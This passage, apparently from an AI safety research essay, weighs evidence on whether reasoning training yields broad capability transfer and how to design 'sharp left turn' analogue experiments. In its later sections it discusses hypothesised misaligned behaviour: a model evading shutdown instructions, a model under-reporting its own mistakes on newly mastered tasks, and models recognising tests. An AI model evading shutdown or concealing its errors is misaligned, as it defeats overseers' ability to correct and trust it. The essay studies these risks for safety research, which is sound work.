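Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, argue for a larger change, a global reorganization of how a model moves from one reasoning step to the next. They compressed the hidden state at the end of each sentence into a short list of numbers, *z*, and described its movement with a switching system:

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t}\,z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

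The policy state *s* is one of a few modes, such as calculating or checking. Each mode has its own rule, given by *A* and *b*, for predicting the next sentence's *z*, with an error *ε*. A table gives the probability of switching from each mode to each other mode.

Switching between modes was further from random after training in all four pairs of base and reasoning models. The other changes were less consistent. The average chance of staying in the same mode rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair but hardly changed in two of the Qwen pairs. On word problems that both versions solved, the 14-billion-parameter base model stayed in each mode for an average of 2.9 sentences and the trained model for 8.7, so the difference isn't just a result of the trained model solving more problems.

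The most relevant test for transfer is whether the same modes appear in different domains. Harrasse and colleagues learned the compression from grade-school word problems and applied it unchanged to other datasets. They compared the switching tables for those problems, a second set of word problems, and MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. The similarity was at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. However, two systems can score high on this measure just because both tend to stay in the same mode. For example, two four-mode systems with 80% and 70% chances of staying in their current mode, and random switching otherwise, have a similarity of 0.92. A second measure, which compares the modes' average positions, gave at least 0.76 and is better evidence that the modes correspond.

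They also steered two base models towards the trained models' switching patterns, testing each on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the models solved between 22% and 60% of these problems in eight new attempts. But the score of zero without steering came from the same attempts used to select the problems, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. Even without steering, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight new attempts. Showing that steering helped would require new attempts without it.

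### Where the accounts conflict

None of the four trained models that Harrasse and colleagues studied had reinforcement learning alone: three learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth was QwQ-32B. The global reorganization they found may therefore only appear to contradict the small drift that Huan and colleagues found and Venhoff and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing. Venhoff and colleagues also found that the kinds of training these four models had change more than timing. Their study would conflict directly with Harrasse and colleagues' only if the same reorganization appeared in a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, such as ORZ-32B, and steering could not reproduce it.

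The measurements also differ in whether they depend on sentence order. Drift is based on the average of the sentences' hidden states, so shuffling them would not change it. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled them, the time spent in each mode usually fell sharply, and the switching system predicted worse than a single rule for all sentences. Training could therefore reorder a model's reasoning steps with little drift.

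A harder disagreement is whether the trained model's organization is new. Harrasse and colleagues describe it in one place as a refinement of a scaffold already present in the base model, because rules fitted to trained models partly predicted base models too. Elsewhere they conclude that it is not inherited from pre-training, because it developed during a training run of their own. In the first quarter of that run, the number of modes the model regularly used on competition mathematics rose from two to nine. Both descriptions could be correct if the individual steps are old and their arrangement is new, as also seems to be the case in the backtracking result.

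### Internal evidence of a general gain

Neither answer would establish a general gain, because a model could use old steps better in one domain or in twenty. Stronger evidence would be a single internal change that is active in domains left out of training, and whose removal lowers performance there. Let *F* be the patterns that training strengthened, usually called features, and let *M* − *F* be a model with those features switched off. The part of the gain in domain *t* that depends on *F* is

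$$G_t=\big[S_t(M_s)-S_t(M_s-F)\big]-\big[S_t(M_0)-S_t(M_0-F)\big]$$

where *M*₀ is the base model, *M*ₛ is the trained model and *S*ₜ is the score. The second bracket corrects for features that were useful all along. Switching off the features for reading numbers might cost both models 10 points in physics, which would make *G* zero. If it cost the trained model 12 points and the base model 2, then 10 points of the gain would depend on them.

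Features that are active in two domains don't necessarily show that the model uses the same reasoning in both. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified a set of features that reinforcement learning had strengthened on mathematics problems. Switching them off lowered the trained model's score from 35.8 to 24.2 on grade-school word problems and from 20.8 to 11.7 on MATH500, while switching off a set of formatting features changed scores by less than a point. The mathematics features were also active during logic puzzles, but switching them off barely changed scores on logic, science, or general knowledge questions.

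*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) comes closer to meeting the criterion. It studied models that were trained only on mathematics but also improved at science and commonsense questions. It identified the features associated with the gain on each task and kept those common to all the tasks. This left 50 features in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 16 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Removing such features from the trained models lowered performance, and amplifying them in the base models raised it.

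These features may still represent something simpler than reasoning, such as giving a complete answer in a usable form. Both models started as base models, and Yin and colleagues found that such models can improve at programming by similar amounts whether they train on mathematics or chat. Features for answering in a usable form would be active in every task, and removing them would lower every score. Strengthening them would improve the model generally without giving it a new ability to reason. To test this, researchers could train another copy of the model on chat and check whether the same features become stronger. They could also switch the features off and count reasoning errors separately from formatting errors.

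A failed removal is harder to interpret than a successful one. A model may have several features that do the same job, so switching off one set may have little effect even if training improved something general. Researchers should try removing progressively larger sets, using the same controls as when removing part of a weight update.

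## Whether domains improve together, and how suddenly

A general gain can reach every domain at once or one at a time, and it can take a few training steps or months. In the DeepMind researchers' breakdown of the sharp left turn, Claim 1, the core of the scenario, is that capabilities improve across many domains. Two optional claims add that the domains improve together (1a) and that they do so in a discrete transition (1b). Scores from before and after training provide evidence about how many domains improved, but almost none about whether they improved together or suddenly.

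### Testing every checkpoint

To measure timing, researchers can save checkpoints throughout a training run and test each one in every domain. The scores below come from two invented runs:

| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Run A* | | | | |
| Mathematics | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Programming | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Planning | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
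| *Run B* | | | | |
| Mathematics | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Programming | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Planning | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The three domains improved together in run A, between steps 100 and 200, but in run B each jumped in a different interval. The first and last columns are the same for both runs, so someone who tested only those checkpoints would conclude that the domains improved together in both. Run B's average rises steadily, 10 points at a time, so someone who tested every checkpoint but looked only at the average would see smooth improvement instead of three jumps.

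Raw scores can also make one steady improvement look like several separate ones. Suppose a single ability grows at a constant rate and adds 1 to the log-odds in every domain between one checkpoint and the next. A domain that starts at 50% then goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, while one that starts at 2% goes to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. In percentage points, the first domain improves mostly at the beginning and the second mostly at the end. Researchers should therefore convert scores to log-odds, or to a fitted capability scale, before they compare timing. The step at which a domain has made half of its total gain then shows when it improved, and the number of steps it takes to go from 10% to 90% of that gain shows how suddenly it improved.

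Both numbers are only as precise as the spacing of the checkpoints. In run A, the three jumps could be almost 100 steps apart. Smoothing makes the numbers even less precise. Microsoft AI (2026) published training curves for its model MAI-Thinking-1 in which each point for mathematics and programming is an average over three adjacent checkpoints. Averaging reduces noise, but it would turn a 30-point jump between two checkpoints into three steps of 10 points. The software-engineering curve comes from a separate phase of training, so we can't tell whether that domain would have risen at the same time as the other two.

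Averaging over training runs with different seeds has the same effect if the jump comes at a different step in each run. Dating the jumps in each run separately is better, because the differences between runs are informative. If mathematics jumps at steps 140, 260 and 410 in three runs, and programming jumps at nearly the same step each time, the two gains probably share a cause. That cause is unlikely to be a planned change in the training data or the learning rate, which would come at the same step in every run. It could still be something as simple as learning the answer format.

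Improvement at different times is weaker evidence that two domains have separate causes, because a single ability that grows gradually may help with easy programming tasks from the start but with long plans only once it is highly reliable.

### Breakpoints across model releases

Outsiders rarely get to test a frontier model's checkpoints, but they can look for sudden changes from one release to the next. Ho and colleagues tested whether their Rosetta Stone formula could detect such a change. They simulated new models whose capabilities rise at a constant rate until a certain date and at a faster constant rate afterward, while benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout. They generated benchmark scores from these trends, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' estimated capabilities. From the fit, they also estimated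 the breakpoint, the date at which the lines meet. If the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, they counted an acceleration as detected.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. The size of the acceleration had little effect on the delay. Noise had a much larger effect, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long on average. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated than when all of them did.

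The method often raises false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If one in five of the periods an analyst examines contained a real acceleration, and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for further investigation. The simulated accelerations began abruptly, but a real one may build up gradually and would then probably take longer to detect.

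When applied to real scores, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024. Progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues point out that time horizons also seem to have started growing faster that year, doubling every four months instead of every seven.

That agreement may be weaker than it looks, because time horizons are an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, many of the best models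 of 2024 had time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from the scale.

A capability index can accelerate even if some domains do not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of its four metrics, at around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML's machine-learning problems, was best fitted by a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on WeirdML's setup, in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. This would fit several narrower gains better than one general gain, but Epoch AI had little statistical power to detect a change in trend in that metric.

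A steeper slope is also different from a jump. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from public models alone for a single step up at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the same data and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The jump would be closer to the transition in Claim 1b than a steeper slope would, but the published points don't show how much of the progress came from each.

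### Pretraining loss as a gauge

Pretraining loss provides a smoother record of progress than benchmark scores do. It measures how badly a base model predicts text that was kept out of its training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)$$

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 37%, taking a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

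In his November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that loss tracks general intelligence. He reports the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make productive use of written reasoning, had one of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI began giving it open mathematics problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

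In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power.

Part of the ratio could be an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the losses may not be corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer divides the same text into fewer tokens, the loss per token goes up even when the predictions are equally good. This could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't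 have caused the 2026 fall itself. The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

### What loss on code shows about other domains

The correlation between code prediction and mathematics results does not by itself show that better prediction of code carries over to mathematics, because the models differ in many ways, as they do in the correlations behind the general factor. Mowshowitz asks how much of the correlation with mathematics exists only because everything improves over time.

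Adding more code to the training data can also lower loss on code, but that gain is narrow. OpenAI itself calls code loss a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. The problem is more serious if changes in data drive much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data.

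*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues that if a model has a low training loss and does well on a benchmark, the benchmark is probably statistically close to the training data. A high score from such a model is therefore weak evidence of far transfer.

Even on a single text, equal falls in loss may not be equally significant. Loss has two parts:

$$L = H + D$$

*H* is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove, and *D* is the divergence between the model's predictions and the best possible ones. If *H* were 0.6, a fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of *D*, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the remainder. Nobody knows the value of *H* for OpenAI's code.

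Loss also misses whatever a model gains after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives these figures:

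| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 index points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no difference in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A flat loss therefore doesn't rule out a broad gain, and it doesn't show whether post-training elicited an existing ability or added a new one.

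Researchers could learn more from loss by measuring it separately on unseen text from each domain at every checkpoint. If the losses on proofs, programs and delivery schedules all started to fall faster at the same step, with no change in the training data, that would be much better evidence of a general gain than a fall in the loss on code alone.

### Jumps that come from pass-or-fail scoring

One objection is that many sudden jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and earns credit only if all of them are right. As a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%, its score goes from 1% to 4%, 12% and 36%. This looks like a sudden jump, but a test that gave partial credit would show steady progress. Ho and colleagues cite related work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that the predictability of benchmark performance depends on the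 metric. OpenAI's mathematics results are open to the same objection, since a proof of an open problem either works or doesn't.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that something changed abruptly inside the model, but the new ability is still real. A program with one fatal error in 20 steps doesn't run, so a model that goes from finishing 1% of such programs to finishing 36% can do things it could almost never do before. With partial-credit scoring, people would mainly have seen the improvement coming sooner.

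Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't easily explain why several domains would jump together. If every step has the same chance of success, a model completes half of its 5-step tasks when that chance reaches 87%. It needs 97% for 20-step tasks and almost 99% for 50-step tasks. Steady improvement would therefore make domains with different task lengths jump at different checkpoints. If they all jumped at the same checkpoint, the chance of success at each step probably rose quickly, or the model learned something that all the tests require, such as the answer format.

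Smooth measures can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a sudden improvement. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a sample concern chemistry, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls by 0.5. The loss on the whole sample falls by only 0.005, about a quarter of what OpenAI's models gained in a year before 2026, and few people would notice it on a graph. Researchers should therefore plot two curves for each domain, one for completed tasks and one for a graded measure such as the share of steps done correctly. If both curves jump at the same checkpoint, pass-or-fail scoring can't fully explain the jump.

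## How much transfer a sharp left turn analogue should show

A training run is a candidate for a sharp left turn analogue if the model improves in several domains at the same checkpoint. Before drawing conclusions about alignment from such a run, experimenters have to decide whether the capability gain was broad enough. They should choose the standard for breadth in advance, because almost any set of scores will look broad under some definition.

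### Why gains must reach untrained domains

The argument for requiring transfer has five steps:

1. A catastrophically dangerous system would need abilities that nobody trained it for, because no developer will directly train a system to disempower humanity.
2. Developers train and test alignment on tasks that a system can already do and in situations they can foresee.
3. In a sharp left turn, alignment fails when the system's abilities spread to domains outside that coverage.
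4. An experiment can show whether alignment survives this spread only if the model's abilities do spread.
5. When a gain stays within the source domain, there is no spread, so the experiment can't test the hypothesis.

The DeepMind researchers made generalization a key part of the threat because of the first step, but that step is open to doubt. Developers deliberately train models to write software and do research, and a system could do great harm by combining such skills. A combination of narrow gains could therefore be dangerous without any transfer. Experiments on that danger would be worthwhile, but it is a different threat.

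The last step also depends on how we define a domain. A model that becomes much better at programming may become able to cheat its tests in ways its alignment training didn't cover. An experiment confined to programming could therefore show whether alignment holds on harder tasks of the same kind, but not whether it extends to other kinds of task, which is the question the sharp left turn raises.

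### Distance, size, uniformity and speed

A target domain should be far from both the capability training and the alignment training. Suppose mathematics training improves a model's answers to medical questions, but its safety training included thousands of medical conversations. Good behaviour on medical questions would then be weak evidence that alignment generalizes, because the safety training already covered medicine.

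If a score rises from 40% to 46%, the model is mostly doing what it could already do, slightly more often. A sharp left turn analogue needs to include some tasks that the model almost never completed before training and often completes afterward.

Claim 1 requires gains in many domains, but the gains don't have to be equal or occur in every domain. A run with large gains in five distant domains and none in a sixth could still test it.

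Only the optional Claim 1b requires a capability gain to be sudden. A burst of results can be more sudden than the growth of the ability behind it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz guesses that Astra's scientific reasoning had improved substantially, and probably across the board. But other models' performance on the same problems convinced him that an unused ability to prove such results had already built up. The speed of a gain still affects how experimenters should interpret a failure. If a gain takes months, developers could repair alignment along the way, so an experiment that withholds alignment training throughout is more like a fast transition than a slow one.

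No one seems to have published a numerical threshold for any of these properties. Neither Soares nor the DeepMind researchers gave a minimum number of domains or a minimum gain. The closest thing in the transfer literature is the cutoff Huan and colleagues used for their Transferability Index, which counts any value above zero as positive transfer. A gain could pass that cutoff and still be too small to let the model do anything new.

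### Three standards

The standards below measure gains in log-odds, which makes gains from different starting scores easier to compare. All gains are relative to a control copy of the model trained for just as long on unrelated material.

| Standard | What the run must show | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A reliable gain in some untrained domains | Whether alignment holds in those domains |
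| Intermediate | In most distant domains, at least double the odds of success and a quarter of the source gain | Claims 1 and 2 |
| Strong | In nearly all distant domains, including planning and self-knowledge, at least half of the source gain, all within one short stretch of training | Claims 1, 1a, 1b and 2 |

The fractions are judgements. Suppose training raises the source score from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds of success by sixteen. A quarter of that gain in log-odds would double the odds in another domain, raising a score of 20% to 33%. Half of it would quadruple the odds, raising 20% to 50%. A fraction alone, like the Transferability Index, can be large just because the source gain is small, so the intermediate standard also requires the odds to double.

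The strong standard includes planning and self-knowledge because together they could produce a capability overhang, one of the DeepMind researchers' mechanisms for a rapid transition. Planning is fairly easy to score, but a model's descriptions of itself can change without any gain in self-knowledge. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports average scores for self-described misalignment of 0.043 in base models, 0.525 in models made to misbehave by fine-tuning, and 0.187 after further training to realign them. If each model described itself accurately, the scores changed because the models' behaviour changed. A better test would be to have a model predict which problems in a set it will solve, then compare its predictions with the results.

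### The standards applied to published experiments

Huan and colleagues' model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics is a natural case to try, because its score rose on every benchmark. Its odds of success in mathematics rose about 4.2-fold, taking the average gain in log-odds over four tests. The gains on the other eight tests, without any correction for guessing, were:

| Test | Score | Odds multiplied by | Share of source gain |
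|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 15.8 | 192% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 3.5 | 88% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 1.8 | 42% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 1.6 | 33% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 1.4 | 21% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 1.2 | 15% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 1.1 | 8% |
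| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 1.0 | 3% |

Only ACPBench and CoQA meet both parts of the intermediate standard, and the odds on ACPBench rise only 1.6-fold with the more plausible starting score of 54.3 from Cheng, Huang and colleagues. The run therefore falls well short of the intermediate standard. It may meet the weak one, but the study didn't train a control copy on unrelated material. Such a control matters because, in Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on chat improved programming as much as training on mathematics did.

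The GURU matrix also falls short, because Cheng and colleagues found that only three of its six domains readily gained from training in the others. Xi and colleagues' results include a clearer case of the weak standard. Training their agents in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by nearly twice as much as training in TextCraft, the next best source, did. But it also lowered their ALFWorld score, so the gain was not broad.

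None of these experiments tested self-knowledge or showed several distant domains improving at the same checkpoint, so none meets the strong standard. Frontier models may have made gains that meet it, but outsiders can't tell which domains the models weren't trained on.

### What Soares, Pope and Byrnes might accept

Soares would probably consider most analogues too weak, since a model that has learned to schedule deliveries can't reshape the world. He also doubts that good behaviour before the transition predicts good behaviour after it. He notes that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness.

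Soares's explanation of why alignment fails is that a capable system has an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve few goals afterwards, and he expects this incentive to overwhelm any trained habit of accepting shutdown. An analogue therefore also needs to reproduce the incentive, which it can do on a small scale by including tasks that the model can complete only by evading a shutdown instruction. Even a run that met the strong standard and included such tasks might not reassure him. He accepts that passing some capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but says he would have to recognize those thresholds when he saw them. An experiment is therefore more likely to support his view than to refute it.

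Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history gives no reason to expect such a jump in AI. Brains learn much faster than evolution changes genes, but before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope estimates that a human brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Human abilities grew quickly because culture removed this bottleneck. AI developers have no bottleneck of that size left to remove, since they already put most of their computing power into training large models directly.

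Pope also thinks that humans became capable in so many domains by gathering knowledge about them over generations, which he compares to extending a model's training data. He therefore sees no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality without comparable new data. He still thinks fast progress is possible, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they seek out useful training data. He considers the second route riskier, but expects most alignment techniques to keep working in either case.

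The experiment Pope proposes doesn't require transfer. Researchers would pick one of eight alignment techniques and one of eleven capability advances, and check whether the advance makes the technique less effective. There are 88 combinations, and Pope expects some interference that ordinary engineering can fix. These tests would be useful, but many of the advances are things like a better optimizer or more efficient training across many processors, so even if alignment survived all of them, we would not know whether it survives new competence in distant domains. A run that met the intermediate standard after training on narrow data would be evidence against Pope's expectation about generality, whatever happened to alignment.

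Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training but thinks Pope's account of human progress is incomplete. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ones make sense, often without an experiment or a proof checker, and build on those. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the transition to AI systems that can carry out this whole cycle themselves in any subject. Each round would give a system new concepts and options that its alignment training never covered. In 2025 he argued that released models couldn't yet do this to any significant degree, and that observing them couldn't settle how well alignment would hold up once models could.

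On this view, even a run that met the strong standard might not be a good analogue if the model stopped learning when its training ended. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes describes a more relevant test, which nobody had run. Researchers would remove everything that depends on linear algebra from a model's training data, then let the finished model read linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject without changes to its weights, because every concept depends on others that the model also lacks. Another participant replies that the model could write explanations for itself and use them in later steps.

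Experimenters could turn this into an analogue by letting the system update its own weights as it studies, then testing its alignment on problems that require the new concepts. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa scores the learning by subtracting the reward a system earns on a task without experience of earlier tasks from the reward it earns with that experience. If a system scores 70% with the experience and 40% without it, the gain is 30 points, or half of the 60 points it could have gained.

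Such systems may not be far off. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has seen some evidence that continual learning is easier than it appears. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that the problem would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

### A decision rule and two invented runs

Suppose a team trains a small model to report its own mistakes, and confirms that it does so in seven domains. It then makes three copies. Two train on different collections of competition mathematics. The third is the control, which trains for equally long on trivia questions with the same answer format. None of the three gets any further honesty training. Before starting, the team registers this rule, based on the intermediate standard:

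1. In mathematics, the trained copy's odds of success must be at least 16 times the control's.
2. A target domain counts if the odds are at least double the control's, the gain in log-odds is at least a quarter of the source gain, and the margin of error excludes zero.
3. At least four of the six target domains must count.
4. In those domains, the trained copy must solve at least a fifth of a set of hard tasks that the starting model failed in all of 64 tries.
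5. If the run passes all four checks, alignment has failed if the copy reports a share of its mistakes on hard tasks at least 10 points below the control's, and if this shortfall is at least 10 points larger than the one on familiar tasks.

The scores on tasks of medium difficulty, averaged over several training runs and corrected for guessing, are:

| Domain | Before | Control | Broad run | Narrow run |
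|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (source) | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Scheduling deliveries | 10 | 20 | 50 | 22 |
| Rebuilding programs | 10 | 25 | 50 | 43 |
| Playing an unfamiliar game | 8 | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Finding faults in machines | 15 | 30 | 50 | 33 |
| Interpreting contracts | 22 | 40 | 45 | 39 |
| Predicting its own success | 20 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

In the broad run, the odds at least doubled in scheduling, programming, the game and fault-finding, so those four domains count. If the model also solves enough of the hard tasks, the run passes as an intermediate analogue. It isn't a strong one, because the model barely improved at predicting its own success and only scheduling reached half of the source gain. In the narrow run, only programming counts, so the run meets the weak standard but fails the rule.

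Without the control, the narrow run would have passed. Its odds more than doubled from their values before training in five of the six target domains, and all five gains exceeded a quarter of the source gain. Most of that improvement also appeared in the control copy, which was trained on trivia, so the mathematics probably didn't cause it. The control could also make the team understate transfer if the trivia had taught the model something broadly useful. If the control copy also began to solve many of the hard tasks, the team should test its alignment too, since it would have made a general gain.

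Whether the broad run passes depends on the threshold. If the rule had required a third of the source gain, the odds would have had to rise 2.5-fold. The game (2.45-fold) and fault-finding (2.33-fold) would have narrowly missed that threshold, and the run would have failed because only two of the six domains met it. The team should report this but shouldn't change the rule after seeing the scores.

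#### Alignment in the same domains

Transfer is only half of what an analogue has to show. The team therefore measures how often each copy reports its mistakes in the six target domains:

| Mistakes reported | Familiar tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 90% | 88% |
| Broad run | 88% | 61% |
| Narrow run | 75% | 74% |

The broad run's copy is about as honest as the control on familiar tasks, but 27 points less honest on hard ones. This fits Claim 2's prediction that alignment holds on tasks the model could already do and fails on tasks it has only recently become able to do. The narrow run's copy became less honest by about the same amount on both, so it probably lost some of the effect of its honesty training across all tasks. If the team had looked only at mathematics scores and overall honesty, both runs would have looked like small sharp left turns.

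The 27-point shortfall could still have a more innocent cause. A better model makes subtler mistakes, and it may fail to report them because it hasn't noticed them. The team could test this by showing the model its own answers in a new session and asking it to find any errors. If it finds the mistakes easily, ignorance doesn't explain why it didn't report them earlier.

It also matters that the team confirmed honest reporting in every target domain before the capability training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows that an alignment effect can easily be missing in distant settings. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. They then gave these two copies, and a third that saw neither set, the same training in mathematics,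 coding and question answering, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies differed in the expected order. On conversations less like the documents, the well-behaved and badly behaved examples had mostly similar effects, and on agent tasks all three copies scored about the same on average. An experimenter who had checked alignment only on the multiple-choice questions might have concluded that alignment failed to generalize as capabilities grew, even though it may never have extended to the conversations or agent tasks.

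As reinforcement learning continued in the same study, alignment scores rose on every conversation test except one about blackmail, which is a reason not to assume that capability training harms alignment. But the study is weak evidence against Claim 2, because the training covered several domains and the tests didn't single out tasks that the models had only just become able to do. OpenAI also notes that some of its alignment training may have made the models better at recognizing tests, which could raise their scores without improving their alignment.

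### The cost of a wrong verdict

A stricter standard accepts fewer narrow runs but also rejects more broad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate runs contain a broad gain and the other 80 contain a narrow one. If a weak standard accepted 95% of the broad runs and 40% of the narrow ones, it would accept 19 broad runs and 32 narrow ones, so most of the accepted runs would not be true analogues. If an intermediate standard accepted 70% of the broad runs and 5% of the narrow ones, it would accept 14 broad runs and only 4 narrow ones, but it would miss 6 broad runs instead of 1.

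Accepting a run in which capability gains transferred only narrowly can mislead developers in different ways, depending on what happened to alignment. If alignment held, they may trust a technique that was never tested on a model with broad new capabilities, and they could discover the problem in a system powerful enough to do serious damage. If alignment got worse, they may abandon a sound technique when a few extra examples would have restored alignment. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to act on a real one.

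If developers reject a broad run in which alignment failed, they may miss an early warning by treating the failure as ordinary forgetting and continuing to train. If alignment held, rejecting the run loses some evidence that their technique works, but this loss is smaller because they can repeat the experiment.

These consequences justify different standards for different results. A failure of alignment in a run that meets only the weak standard is worth investigating, because missing a real warning would do much more harm than running an unnecessary follow-up experiment. A run should have to meet at least the intermediate standard before developers cite it as evidence that their alignment technique is safe.

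Requiring every experiment to meet the strong standard could defeat the purpose of an analogue, even though it would be safer in theory. A model that suddenly improves at planning, self-knowledge and most other distant domains may no longer be weak enough to study without risk.
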